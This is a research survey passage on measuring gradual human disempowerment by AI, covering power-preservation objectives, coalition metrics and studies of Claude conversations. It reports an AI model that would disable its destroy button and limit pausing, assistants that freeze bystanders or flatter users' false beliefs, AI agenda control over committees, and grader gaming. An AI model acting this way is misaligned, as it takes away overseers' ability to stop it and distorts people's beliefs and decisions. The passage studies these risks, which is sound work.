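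Heitzig and Potham especially want to protect a person's last bit, meaning the last choice between two outcomes. With ξ = 1, nothing the AI gives to one other person who also has 1 bit can make up for taking it away. But the protection weakens quickly as more people gain. If two other people each rise from 1 bit to 3, P goes up even though the first person has lost everything. To protect one person against any gains for a million others at 1 bit each, ξ would have to be about 20, and the total would then depend almost entirely on whoever has the least power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may look extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, but a modest ξ does not secure such rights in a large population.

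The formula also lowers P whenever the population grows. P is 1 for two people with 2 bits each, but −1 for eight such people. Heitzig and Potham keep the set of people fixed in their model and expect problems with population and with who counts as human when the model gets very large. An AI that could affect birth rates would have to resolve both.

### Time, uncertainty and restraint

An AI that considered only the present might give people a great deal of power today and ruin them tomorrow. Heitzig and Potham's full objective covers the future as well:

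L = −log₂ (expected value of [sum over time of γᵗ 2^(−ηP)]^ρ).

Here t counts steps into the future, γ makes later steps count for less, η (eta) penalises uneven power over time, and ρ (rho) penalises uncertainty. With η and ρ set to 1 and no discounting, a population with P = 1 in each of two periods scores 0, while one with P = 3 and then P = −1 scores about −1.09, despite the same average. A gamble also scores lower than a certain outcome with the same average. At a single moment, a certain P of 1 gives L = 1, while a coin toss between 3 and −1 gives about −0.09.

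The AI chooses among actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, and a parameter β sets how much more likely. When β = 1, an action that scores one bit higher than another is twice as likely. When β = 5, it is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. Any formula for power will probably leave something out, and any model of the world contains errors, so an AI that always maximised the score might sacrifice whatever the formula had missed. The drawback of soft maximisation is that the AI sometimes chooses an action it has scored lower. With β = 1, this happens a third of the time in a choice between two actions one bit apart. That may be tolerable when the AI is making a suggestion, but it is hardly tolerable when the AI is carrying out a foreclosure.

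A bank might prefer to use the same score, L, as a constraint. Heitzig and Potham mention this option, in which the AI does its ordinary work for whoever employs it but may not take actions that reduce human power in the long run. This is closer to existing regulation, and the bank could keep software that screens loans. The researchers warn that some situations might leave no permitted action, and they analyse only the version in which human power is the AI's whole objective.

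### What the AI would probably do

Most predictions about what an AI built to preserve human power would do come from calculations on very small models. The AI would avoid overwhelming people with too many options. It would also tend to follow social norms, because people make plans assuming that others will follow them. If power rises in proportion to resources, the AI would divide resources equally.

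An AI built to preserve human power would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who wants one of two things done and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the AI acts on the first answer, the person gets what they want 90% of the time. If it asks for one confirmation, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, the person almost always gets what they want but has to wait longer. With a 1% discount per step, the person has 0.67 bits of power with no confirmation, 0.89 with one and 0.88 with two, so the AI asks once. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, the AI asks back twice at the same error rate. An AI that maximised plain empowerment would have no reason to ask, since that measure ignores human mistakes.

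The AI would also make binding commitments where it could. For example, a loan applicant who knows that certain documents guarantee a review can plan for it, while one who has to guess may not apply. Heitzig and Potham prove that an AI loses nothing by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway, and usually gains. But their proof assumes one perfectly rational person, and they note that an AI could rarely communicate a complicated policy in full.

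Their most troubling prediction is that in most cases the AI would leave its pause button working but disable its destroy button. In their model, the AI controls whether people can use each button. A working button adds one bit to a person's power because it gives the person another choice. But people lose the AI's help while it is paused, and lose it forever if they destroy it. In one numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI allows pausing only if it expects people to pause it at fewer than about one in eleven opportunities.

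The proof behind this figure seems to understate the problem. It uses −y^(−ξη) as the score for a person who has y bits, whereas the objective defined earlier gives −2^(−ξηy). With the objective's formula, and ξ and η both set to 1, the limit drops to about one opportunity in a thousand, and each further bit of help roughly halves it. So the more people depend on the AI, the less it lets them pause it, which is very close to the danger the objective is supposed to prevent.

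Heitzig and Potham list resistance to being paused or destroyed among the incentives that may be undesirable. They leave the question open because the AI resists only when it calculates that people would otherwise lose power. This defence is weak, since people most need to stop an AI when its calculations are wrong. The AI would also be deciding when to accept people's authority to stop it, and that authority is part of human oversight.

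Heitzig and Potham offer a partial remedy for dependence. Designers could make the AI assume that at every step it might break down or turn against people. It would then have a reason to keep the loan staff able to work without it. They have not shown how large the assumed risk would have to be, or whether this assumption would also make the AI accept the destroy button.

Heitzig and Potham also name manipulation as a problem, because people sometimes do better when they hold false beliefs about each other. If many depositors were about to withdraw their money from a bank, an AI could tell each of them that the others were staying. If they believed it, the bank would survive and everyone would keep more options. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts. They also warn that an AI doing research might gain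 more power than the people it serves, because only the AI could understand some of its findings.

The 2025 paper includes the only learning experiment for this objective. The experiment used a gridworld, a simulated board on which agents move from square to square. A locked door kept a simulated person out of part of the board. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. The experiment included only one person, so it could not test the formula for combining many people's power.

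### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests how an assistant that serves one user affects a bystander in the same space. The paper counts the assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time, is lower with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

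A theorem in the paper gives a sufficient condition for the bystander to lose overall. Some of the assistant's actions help the user and make the bystander lose at least δ bits each. Let m be how many more times the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, with later actions counting for less, and let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else. The condition is that m × δ is greater than ε. The theorem does little more than add up losses and gains, and it does not predict how often a trained assistant will take such actions.

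To find out, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walk towards goals, which reappear elsewhere once reached, and the assistant moves boxes that may be in the way. The researchers generated 400 random five-by-five layouts, 100 for each level of assistant ability. They trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

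| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues think that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options, so it had less reason to interfere. This apparently minor modelling choice may have mattered more than the assistant's abilities.

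Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the plain sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. This experiment comes closest to testing Heitzig and Potham's proposal, although a plain sum does not favour the weaker person as their formula does. The result also suggests a commercial obstacle, since a bank that pays for an assistant will be reluctant to choose one that serves the bank less well in order to protect people who are not paying.

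### From toy worlds to institutions

The range from 27% to 96% does not measure how often real assistants harm bystanders. Three agents and several boxes on 25 squares are bound to get in each other's way, and the figures might well be lower on a larger board. They also depend on what the assistant is compared with. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the assistant left the box where it was. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, although the bystander had lost no power compared with having no assistant at all. A regulator would face the same choice of comparison at the bank, where customers may have less power than they had under human loan officers but more than they would have with no bank nearby.

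Small models can show that a result is possible and why it happens. Yang and colleagues' assistants had no hostile aim and often no information about the bystander's goal, yet they reduced the bystander's control. One clear example like this refutes the claim that an assistant is harmless because it serves its user faithfully. Heitzig and Potham's button calculation similarly exposes an incentive that a verbal description of the objective would not show.

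The models leave out much of what makes institutions hard to control. The bystander in Yang and colleagues' model never complains, adapts or moves to another bank. Heitzig and Potham study one AI with a single model of the world, while gradual disempowerment results from many systems that serve rival owners. Their objective would also build a political decision into the AI, because the value of ξ determines how much one person may lose for the benefit of others. If a company sets that value, the people whose power the AI protects have no say in the decision.

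The total also counts only the power of individuals. In a large electorate, each voter has almost no power over the result, even though the voters together determine it. Heitzig and Potham note that one could instead measure what every group of people can achieve by acting together, but they do not develop this version.

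## How can a group's control over its decisions be measured?

Suppose the bank's lending committee has five members and decides by majority. No member can settle a policy alone, but any three who agree can. Scoring each member separately would miss the control that three members have together.

Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux, a mathematician and a policy researcher at the US research nonprofit RAND, propose a way to track such power in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. It is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. On the bank's committee, all 16 groups of three or more are decisive, and the ten groups of exactly three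 are minimal.

### Counting coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux use three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. Composition matters most when AI systems receive seats. The table shows how the ten minimal coalitions change as AI members replace people on the committee.

| AI members | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
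| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the three remaining people can still decide without AI support, but only if they all agree. With three, only the AI members can decide by themselves. Moon and Boudreaux want to detect losses that accelerate, but on this committee the first AI member causes the largest loss, removing six of the ten all-human coalitions even though people still hold four of the five seats.

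The size of the minimal coalitions shows whether fewer people can set the policy. If the bank cut the committee to three people and gave AI no seats, every minimal coalition would still be all human, but it would need only two people instead of three.

The distribution of decisive coalitions describes which groups of members can settle which choices, and whether the same members keep appearing in those groups. Suppose a committee has four people with one vote each and an AI member with three votes, and a policy needs four of the seven votes to pass. The AI holds one of the five seats but belongs to four of the five minimal decisive coalitions, because it needs only one ally. The people can outvote it only if all four agree.

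### Control without a vote

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human control. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions, as on the three-person committee. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, as in the table. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape the options that reach human decision-makers. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agenda control as practically invisible because people never learn which options the AI excluded.

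Counting votes cannot detect influence that comes from arranging the votes. Suppose all five members are people, and an AI system without a vote arranges their choice among policies A, B and C as two successive votes. Two members rank the policies A, B, C. Two others rank them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

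The order of the votes now determines the winner. If the committee first chooses between B and C, B wins that vote but then loses to A, so A is adopted. If it starts with A and C, B is adopted, and if it starts with A and B, C is adopted. The AI system can therefore obtain whichever policy it favours by choosing the order, even though all ten minimal coalitions consist of people.

Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved in the 1970s that this problem is widespread in theory. When policies vary in several respects, such as interest rates, loan sizes and collateral, majority voting usually has no stable winner, and a suitable series of votes can lead to almost any policy. But political scientists have found that these voting cycles are fairly rare in practice. Leaving options out is probably the greater danger, because it can change the decision even when there is no cycle. If the system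 finds forty workable policies and presents three, the committee may unanimously choose the best of the three and never see one that every member would have preferred.

One could extend the coalition count by treating the choice of agenda as a separate decision. The AI system would then appear as a decisive coalition of one in choosing which drafts the committee sees. This requires someone to notice that drafting is a decision and to check whether members could have added their own options. The bank could also restore excluded drafts in a sample of cases and record how often the committee chose one.

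### The end state and its relatives

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux treat this state as the point of irreversibility and suggest monitoring how far a group is from it.

Social choice theorists have long studied rules that concentrate power in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains the best-known result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He proved that if such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two, it has a dictator, meaning one person whose strict preferences always prevail.

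One proof works by shrinking decisive coalitions. Suppose Ann and Ben form a decisive coalition. Ann ranks three options A, B, C, Ben ranks them C, A, B, and everyone else ranks them B, C, A. Ann and Ben both prefer A to B, so the group must rank A above B. If the group also ranks A above C, Ann has prevailed against everyone else, because nobody else prefers A to C. Otherwise the group ranks C at least as high as A and therefore above B, and Ben has prevailed, because nobody else prefers C to B. Arrow's conditions extend this power to every other pair of options. The same argument splits larger coalitions, so repeating it leaves a single decisive person.

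The philosopher Allan Gibbard examined rules that allow looser ties. Under such rules, C may tie with both A and B even though A ranks above B, and neither Ann nor Ben has to prevail alone. Gibbard showed that these rules produce oligarchies, of which a dictatorship is the one-member case. The members of an oligarchy can settle anything together, and each can veto any choice.

Moon and Boudreaux's end state has the same structure. Every decisive coalition in a finite group contains a minimal one, so if there is only one minimal coalition, no decision can pass unless all of its members agree.

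Relaxing Arrow's demands further does not remove veto power. Blair and Pollak (1982) studied rules that keep Arrow's other conditions but require only that the group's strict preferences never form a cycle. They proved that when there are more options than people, at least one person can veto some minimum number of pairs of options. As the number of options grows, the share of pairs that some person can veto approaches 100%. A regulator who counted only the coalitions that can pass a policy could overlook a member who can block most changes.

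These theorems describe which rules are possible but give no reason to expect a committee to drift towards oligarchy. The bank's majority rule avoids Arrow's conclusion because it can produce cycles instead of a consistent ranking.

The end state is also a poor warning sign by itself. If five people must agree unanimously on every decision, their only minimal coalition is the whole committee. They meet the formal condition even though AI has no role and every person has a veto. Five AI members who decide by majority have ten minimal coalitions, so they are far from the end state, but no person has any say. Distance from the end state indicates how concentrated power is, but whether people hold that power also depends on who belongs to the coalitions.

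### Comparing the metrics with voting-power indices

Political scientists have several ways to measure how much influence each member of a voting body has. Lionel Penrose invented the best known, now called the Banzhaf index after John Banzhaf, in 1946. It is the share of all the ways the other members could vote in which a member's vote would change the result. On the five-member majority committee, a member's vote changes the result when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5%.

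The index is useful when votes have different weights. The AI member with three votes out of seven can change the result in 14 of 16 cases, while each person can change it in only two. The Shapley–Shubik index instead measures how often each member turns a coalition into a winning one, across every order in which members could join. By this measure, the AI has 60% of the power and each person has 10%, although the AI has only 43% of the votes.

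These indices give a seat the same score whether a person or an AI system occupies it. A regulator could add up the people's share, but on the majority committee this total falls by 20 percentage points with each seat that passes from a person to an AI system. The steady decline doesn't show that AI systems can decide alone once they hold three seats, which is clear from the minimal coalitions because one of them then contains only AI systems.

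The Banzhaf calculation also assumes that members vote independently, which is doubtful for AI. If two AI members are copies of the same model and always vote alike, they act as one member with two votes. Together they can change the result in six of the eight ways that the three people could vote, and each person's figure falls from 37.5% to 25%. The table of minimal coalitions has the same weakness because it counts the two copies as separate members.

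A company that supplies both copies may have considerable influence over the committee without holding a seat. Calling a copy's seat an "AI" seat therefore leaves unclear whose preferences it represents. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory earlier, to the development of AI systems. It treats decisions throughout development as collective choices among stakeholders whose preferences may conflict, and proposes using formal criteria to judge the procedures for making them.

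### Formal authority and actual influence

Coalition counts are easiest to apply where written rules specify who votes and how many votes a decision needs. Much of the bank's work has no such rules. A policy may pass through a draft, a legal review and a quick approval, so an analyst has to judge who could really have stopped it.

Even on a committee with clear rules, a person who always votes as the AI advises, like the loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends, still counts as a human member, so the metrics would overstate human control. They can also overstate the control of AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a conformist on a three-person committee who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. Zelig is on the winning side of every majority vote, so he formally counts as a dictator despite having no preferences of his own.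 An AI member that simply agreed with a colleague could be counted as a dictator for the same reason.

Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. Trends in these measures would reflect some of AI's informal influence on decisions.

The claim that the end state is irreversible requires further assumptions. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons to expect irreversibility: AI systems in control would have to choose to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex. Only the first follows from who belongs to the decisive coalitions, and it holds only if nobody outside the group can change its rules. For example, the bank's shareholders can reverse an AI majority on the lending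 committee if they can dissolve the committee and someone will enforce their decision.

The second and third reasons depend on facts about skills and costs that a list of coalitions does not contain. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models the loss of skills directly, with equations in which delegation reduces practice and disuse causes forgetting. The model has a critical threshold for irreversible dependency, but the threshold concerns human capability rather than voting rules.

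### From metrics to requirements

Moon and Boudreaux recommend agency evaluations, which would test how AI changes human decision-making by measuring when it reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the options people see. Existing evaluations mostly examine an AI system's capabilities, safety and alignment. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) cites a related 2025 benchmark, HumanAgencyBench, which evaluates how well AI assistants support human agency. It doesn't test the make-up of a deciding group, so it could not replace the evaluations Moon and Boudreaux want.

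They also ask policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas, including democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could treat the composition of coalitions as a measurable dimension of AI risk. Organisations would track that composition and test whether they could restore human decision-making.

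The wording of a participation threshold would matter a lot. Suppose the bank's committee has three people and two AI members, and a policy needs four votes. Every decisive coalition then includes at least two people, which would satisfy a rule that every such coalition include a person. But the people could not pass anything without an AI member's vote, not even a motion to remove the AI members. A stronger rule would require that people can form a decisive coalition by themselves, at least for decisions about AI's role.

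Even the stronger rule would not guarantee that people use their authority. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) observes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, and disputes the assumption that such review preserves accountability. A participation threshold based only on the seats people hold would rest on the same assumption.

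No government or company appears to have applied the three metrics to a real institution. In June 2026 Boudreaux said that RAND was still developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. In *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary for the conservative Christian outlet The Washington Stand, Robert Maginnis urges NIST to set enforceable participation thresholds and attributes the idea to RAND. Moon and Boudreaux themselves only ask policymakers to consider minimum requirements and suggest that NIST add a measurement.

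## What do measurements of real AI use show?

Researchers have tried most of the measures described so far only on small simulations or invented examples. Kulveit and colleagues proposed cruder societal indicators, but nearly two years later no statistical agency appears to publish AI's share of GDP or how much money AI spends without supervision. The complexity of legislation is easier to study because laws are public and anyone can count their words and cross-references. But laws were growing longer for decades before legislators had AI, so a rising count would be weak evidence of AI's influence. In April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux wrote that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making.

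Much of the data comes from AI companies and describes how customers use their products. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that 77% of business uses through its programming interface followed automation patterns, in which the customer hands over a task, compared with about 50% on its consumer site, Claude.ai. The *Economic Index March 2026 report* found that collaborative use had since risen slightly in both. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* added hourly usage patterns and a survey on how people think AI is changing their work and opportunities. A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, aims to collect indicators for the economy, culture and social systems alongside related news. Such data can show how much work people give to AI, but not whether those people could still change the outcome.

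### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of individual users. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product. Two of the other researchers had worked on "Gradual Disempowerment".

The study treats a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince them that the forest is worthless scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

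Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and shapes how the patient understands the illness. Whether this harms the patient depends on what the doctor does.

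One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For example, asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, while handing over many decisions across different parts of life counts as severe. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale because rating a moderate case as severe still counts as agreement. The filter missed just over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

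Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. Severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer. Personal topics had much higher rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

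In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude often agreed with what users already suspected, for example by telling people who believed in a conspiracy against them that the evidence was "CONFIRMED". It seldom invented falsehoods. In other conversations it declared users' partners "toxic" or wrote complete romantic messages for users to send. Some of those users later expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

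To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Personal topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics. New Claude models came out around the same time, but the increase was too gradual for their release to explain it fully. The people who send feedback may also have changed. If models made fewer obvious errors, fewer users would complain about them, and troubling personal conversations would make up more of the sample.

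Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. Approval was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments. Those signs often included regret. User satisfaction is therefore a poor warning signal when people don't realise that an AI has misled them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during AI training, by using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. This did not change the share of such replies much.

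The study cannot show whether anyone lost influence over society. It covers one company's assistant and treats each conversation separately, so the researchers call for interviews, studies that follow users across sessions, and randomised trials. The definition of situational disempowerment is a more basic limitation. Sharma and colleagues write that even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation. By the same reasoning, a rejected loan applicant who knows why nobody will hear an appeal is not situationally disempowered. The researchers acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment, so the low rates they found are not evidence against it.

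### Testing the assistants themselves

Conversation data reflects both an assistant's behaviour and the habits of the people who choose it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by giving 25 AI models the same simulated requests. For each of six behaviours, an AI model wrote 3,000 candidate messages, and an automated procedure selected 500 good and varied ones. Another model scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for specified faults. For example, an assistant lost seven points if it gave a student the full solution when the student had asked for guidance.

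| Behaviour | Test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A user puts an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, above conventional benefits such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A detailed message contains one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A user asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
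| Encourage learning | A student wants guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A user proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported human agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. They averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, while xAI's models averaged 17.8%. Some newer models scored lower than older ones. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025 and have successors, so these scores are now mainly a historical baseline.

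The scores also depend on contested judgments about what supports a person's agency. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate a sample of the replies. The AI judge's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, while individuals averaged only 0.32 with the rest of the group. The AI judge was closer to average opinion than most individuals were, but people evidently disagree about what good support looks like. For example, someone who wants an AI companion may not regard a refusal as support.

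### What people want to delegate

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, between April and July 2026. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and chose how much of each an AI should do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (nothing) to 4 (everything), answers averaged 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Only 15% of all answers favoured complete automation, and 16% favoured none.

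People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do considerably more. After adjustment for trust and other factors, those who had already used AI for a task wanted slightly more automation of it, while privacy concerns made no measurable difference. Using AI for a task may make people more willing to delegate it, or people who like automation may start using AI earlier. A single survey cannot distinguish these explanations. If the first is correct, the limits people state today will shift as they delegate more, so regulators should not treat them as fixed.

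Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps control of important decisions. For example, one participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before booking. The written answers support this conclusion only weakly. People asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48.0% of answers and explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override its work in only 8.8%, though some may have taken that right for granted. The survey also leaves out political decisions, so it is weak evidence of what people want from institutions that use AI to govern them.

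### When adoption increases a person's power

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to using adoption as a warning sign, because programmers would not necessarily have lost power even if everyone used AI to write all their code. Two programmers might both have AI write 100% of their code. One, who used to finish one program a month, might now build ten and keep the best, while the other might accept whatever the AI produced without understanding it.

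More detailed usage data still does not fully show whether human oversight is declining. Anthropic's findings on its coding agent, reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, show that the longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users who approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. Oversight would therefore seem to be declining if measured by approvals but increasing if measured by interruptions. Longer runs also give users more time to interrupt, so the number of interruptions may overstate their attention.

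*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a better criterion: whether people can still change the objectives, rules and authority involved in the decisions they delegate. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping that ability, and the existential danger arises if they lose it permanently. A programmer would meet the criterion if they could still make the software do something different, and the hypothetical bank would meet it if its lending committee could still adopt a policy that the AI advised against.

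Interviews can uncover attitudes that counts of chatbot use miss. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Many felt more capable in their own lives, but they seldom felt more able to influence institutions or society. One German participant said "I can't stop it" about AI's effect on society.

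But people's reports may not match what they gained. One business owner kept using a chatbot that had repeatedly promised her an investor presentation and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it. She felt its overall help outweighed the failure, and she may have been right. People with unstable lives reported the largest gains, and Sharma and colleagues found higher disempowerment potential in conversations with vulnerable users. The two studies cover different people, but together they suggest that self-reports may be least reliable for those most at risk.

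"A few quick thoughts" also suggests testing whether people can predict important features of a system's behaviour. An employer could ask programmers what their software will do with an unusual input, then run it. The bank could ask committee members which applicants a new rule would exclude. These tests would help identify people who approve work they don't understand, as would planting errors for reviewers to find. But people can predict a system without controlling it, as when an applicant correctly expects an automatic refusal. A stronger test would be to ask people to bring about a particular change and record whether they succeed, which is close to measuring goal-attainment power.

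### From individual users to society

Even accurate measurements of every user would not be enough to measure AI's effect on society. Suppose a bank has ten programmers, AI doubles each one's output, and the bank keeps five. Interviews with those five might find that each has more control over the software than before. The interviews would miss the five who left, and might also miss that those who stayed have less bargaining power because the bank needs fewer programmers.

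Individual gains can also cancel out. A rejected loan applicant who writes an appeal with AI may have a better chance than the others. If every applicant does so, the bank receives thousands of polished appeals and may use AI to answer them. Each applicant can then argue better but be no more likely to get a loan.

Small effects on individuals can also add up to a large effect on a group. Imagine that 10,000 people use the same assistant to write comments on the forest project, and that 52% of them oppose it. If the assistant's wording turns 300 opponents' comments into supportive ones, most comments will support the project. A study of the conversations would still find that 97% of the comments matched their writers' positions.

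The Effective Altruism Forum post *I started with a workplace question* treats the step from individual to societal effects as an open research question. It calls for indicators of how often AI shapes important decisions and how much influence people keep over those decisions.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose measuring power between groups, starting with academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. For each pair, the index would describe the resources one group has, how it uses them, which of the other group's actions it can affect, and how much it changes the likelihood of those actions. It would also include what a group must give up to exert or resist influence. For example, a technology company's resources might be money and data, while a government can influence the company by passing laws.

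Kim and colleagues warn against reducing a group's power to a single total, because there may be no common scale for things like money and legal authority. They suggest that experts choose the indicators through repeated anonymous surveys, with feedback after each round, until their answers stabilise. The index is still a framework without scores, and its indicators would be imperfect. For instance, counting a company's press releases would only roughly measure its influence on the political agenda.

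The index also defines power as a relation among human actors, so it would track a different problem from gradual disempowerment. It could show that technology companies were gaining power over governments. But if companies, governments and the public all became equally dependent on AI, the gaps between them might not change, even though people as a whole had lost influence.

### How to game an indicator

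An indicator becomes less reliable once a company has something to gain from a better score. In Sharma and colleagues' preference-model test, the AI grader sometimes rated identical advice differently because one answer included a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained to satisfy this grader might learn to add the phrase while still making the user's decisions. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers against treating their scores as targets.

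Societal indicators have similar loopholes. A bank employee who approves everything an AI proposes would lower both measured unsupervised AI spending and the share of decisions that AI appears to make. A legislature could make its laws look simpler by moving complicated rules into separate regulations, which citizens might find harder to follow.

Sturgeon and colleagues designed their method so that researchers can generate new test questions, which would make it harder for developers to game the test by preparing assistants for known ones. Measurements based on conversation data are harder to protect from gaming because companies control access to the data. Sharma and colleagues published their classification instructions so that others could compare different assistants. But a company that applied them to its own users' conversations would be evaluating itself, and outsiders could not check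 the result without access to those private conversations.

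## How could the activity of many AI agents be tracked as a whole?

Suppose a regulator inspects the lending agents of ten banks, one bank at a time, and finds that each agent works well. The ten reports would not show how much of the country's lending now depends on AI, that eight of the ten agents run on the same company's model, or how often the banks make the same mistake. Suppose each agent wrongly refuses one in ten creditworthy applicants. If the agents err independently, only one in a thousand creditworthy applicants who apply to three banks will be refused by all three, but if the three agents share a model and make identical mistakes, one in ten will be.

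*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls such effects diffuse because they are hard to observe in a single case and most apparent across many. For example, bias in a hiring agent may show up only when someone compares many companies that use such agents. Other dangers arise from how agents interact. One agent moving money out of an investment causes little trouble, but a vast number doing so at once could crash the market. Automated trading programs reacted to each other in a similar way during the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour.

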